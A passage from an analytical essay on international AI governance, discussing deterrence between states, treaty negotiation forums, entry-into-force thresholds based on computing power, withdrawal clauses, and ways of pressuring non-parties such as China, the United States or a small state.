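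Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rivals to use such threats even without a treaty. In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that a state would not try to dominate the others with AI because it would expect them to sabotage its project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

Nuclear deterrence works differently, as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. In its model, a nuclear first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

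(*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) ÷ *π*,

where *I* is the cost of attacking, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons first. With *I* at 1 and *D* at 100, the prize must exceed about 12 if *π* is 90%, and 910 if *π* is 10%. The fear of retaliation therefore keeps the peace. The paper argues that nothing comparable would restrain an AI race, because the loser would be too weak to retaliate against a winner that controlled its system. If the winner lost control, everyone would suffer anyway.

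The assumption that the winner would dominate completely is a strong one. But if it is even roughly right, a rival has to act before the system is finished, so it needs to know how close the system is to completion. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the proposal understates this problem. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions whether great powers would see each other's progress clearly.

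*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the threat "just isn't credible", because neither the United States nor China could carry out the necessary attacks without nuclear weapons. The two sides might also misjudge each other. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that nobody knows what states' red lines on AI are, or whether AI companies and their scientists would be lawful targets in a war. It recommends that governments agree on both points in advance.

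*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, defends the idea by arguing that sabotage would be self-defence against a state seeking total power, and that norms will adapt. It may be right about norms. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more balanced. It accepts that deterrence could slow AI and leave more time for safety research, and that a race carries its own risk of war. But it expects the slowdown to be temporary, since better chips and methods would make projects harder to stop.

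An agreement does not need to authorise force. States that felt threatened enough would act anyway, and a clause permitting attacks would give a hesitant government another reason not to sign. A commitment not to attack any data centre that is open to inspectors would be more useful.

### Where to negotiate, and when to start

A government that opposes an agreement can often do more damage inside the negotiations than outside them. In November 2026 the 128 parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel objected, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so one objection was enough to block negotiations.

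*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a week of talks weakened a proposal for binding rules. At the start of the week, a majority favoured negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday night, the proposed protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. Russia refused to accept the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by half past three in the morning. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which may never be legally binding. Løvold favours a treaty, but even the UN's disarmament chief, who called the outcome a significant achievement, conceded that people could see it as a disappointment.

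The alternative is to negotiate without the objectors. Consensus talks under the same convention failed to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1996, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere, and they signed a ban the next year. More than 160 states joined, although the United States, Russia and China never did. The ban still protected many civilians, because each country that stops laying mines makes its own battlefields safer. A small coalition could expect a similar benefit from testing models and reporting incidents, but not from a cap on training that the leading developers ignored.

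Drafters can protect early members by delaying a treaty's entry into force until enough other countries have joined. The treaty banning all nuclear test explosions takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, so any one of them can block it. It opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it. The Montreal Protocol named no such states. It needed only 11 ratifications, as long as those countries accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

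An AI agreement could count computing power in the same way. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that about three quarters of the computing power in known large AI clusters was in the United States and 15% was in China. If a cap took effect once its parties held two thirds of the total, the United States would have to join but China would not. A threshold above 85% would require both. A country with that large a share could still block the cap, but unlike a list of named countries, a percentage would adjust as other countries built data centres.

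### Leaving the agreement

Countries that stay outside a treaty can also lead members to leave it. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice of withdrawal from the landmine treaty, because Russia had never joined it and had invaded Ukraine. Finland's withdrawal took effect in January 2026, eight months before the Finnish president launched the call for control of frontier AI.

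Leaving out a withdrawal clause would not prevent this. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party to a treaty without such a clause usually can't withdraw, but a government that felt endangered might break the agreement. Finke chose four months' notice with a particular danger in mind, that a non-party that was far behind might get enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and begin to build a data centre. Developers of gigawatt-scale sites plan on at least 12 months, but four months' notice would free the parties in time even if the non-party matched the fastest construction so far.

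Finke cites a study of 86 agreements, roughly 70% of which require more than four months' notice. Finke's argument for a shorter period is reasonable for a cap near the size of today's largest training runs, but it does not suit a cap as low as the MIRI draft's, because the chips for a run of that size could fit in an existing building. Finke also assumes that parties cannot see or prevent the build-up. If inspectors or satellites gave them earlier warning, a longer notice period would be safe.

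At the other extreme, the MIRI draft would require a departing state to destroy its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, or hand them over to the Executive Council's control, during its 12 months' notice. This would stop a state from using membership to gain access to technology and then leaving to race. But the United States is unlikely to accept a treaty that would make it give up its AI industry if it ever left, and a government determined to race would keep its chips anyway.

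Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters. These might discourage either side from leaving, but whichever side used them first would gain an advantage. A shorter notice period with inspections until the last day is more realistic. The agreement could also let parties suspend the cap immediately if agreed tests showed that a non-party's model had crossed the danger threshold, so that they would have less reason to abandon the whole agreement.

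### A small state outside

Suppose the United States, China and most other countries have joined, and a country about the size of Bolivia invites an AI company to train a forbidden model there. Nearly every remedy would help. The parties could offer the government far more computing than the company would bring, or close their markets to the country, which would hurt its economy much more than theirs. They could also refuse to supply it with chips and tell their citizens not to work there. The company would need about 1,000 H100s to finish a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in a month, and getting them would be difficult if every major supplier were watching for such purchases.

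The remaining danger is that a country does the same run slowly and in secret. With 100 smuggled chips it would take about ten months, and better methods will reduce the computing it needs. A powerful protector would also make it harder to act against the country, as Russia's veto did with North Korea. But the parties would have time to find the site and press the government, and they should almost never need to bomb the site.

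### China or the United States outside

The same remedies look very different against a country that can build the system itself:

| Remedy | China outside, United States inside | United States outside |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Useful if they include chips and a say in the rules | Weak, except for matching restraint by China |
| Trade measures | Expensive for both sides | Rules on sales reach American companies, but not their internal work |
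| Chip denial | Slows China until its own chips improve | Almost useless |
| Rules on citizens abroad | Few Chinese researchers affected | Some foreign staff affected, but hard to enforce |
| Security Council | China can veto | The United States can veto |
| Force | Risk of nuclear war | Risk of nuclear war |

If China stayed outside, the parties could keep denying it chips for a while, but trade penalties would be much harder to keep up. In October 2025 China announced strict controls on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for many electronic parts. The United States agreed to a trade truce within weeks, and China suspended the controls. The parties could still offer China access to the chips it has struggled to replace, in return for inspections. That offer becomes a little less attractive every year as China gets better at making its own chips.

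If the United States stayed outside, the parties would lose their main source of leverage, because American companies design most AI chips and American law already governs their sale. The Netherlands could refuse to supply ASML's machines to American factories, but it is unlikely to, because the machines contain American parts and the United States is its main military ally.

Rules about what companies may sell would be more likely to last. The EU applies its AI Act to any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the voluntary code that helps companies comply with the act, despite their own government's hostility to European technology rules. Meta refused. Europe is too large a market for most of these companies to give up. Parties could require the same tests and incident reports from every company that sells to their citizens, wherever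 its headquarters are. Trump has threatened tariffs over such rules, so countries would be safer imposing them as a group than alone.

Sales rules have much less effect on what a company does before it sells anything. The parties could refuse a finished product unless the developer proved it had contained its agents during training, but they could not stop a company, or the American government, from building a dangerous system for its own use.

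Only the government concerned could stop that, so the best use of a smaller agreement might be to make it easier for that government to join later. Its members could start now with the framework described earlier, add common conditions for selling models, and write the cap on training as a protocol that takes effect only when both the United States and China ratify it. Neither country would have to limit its training before the other did, and the countries that had already joined would lose little if the cap never took effect.
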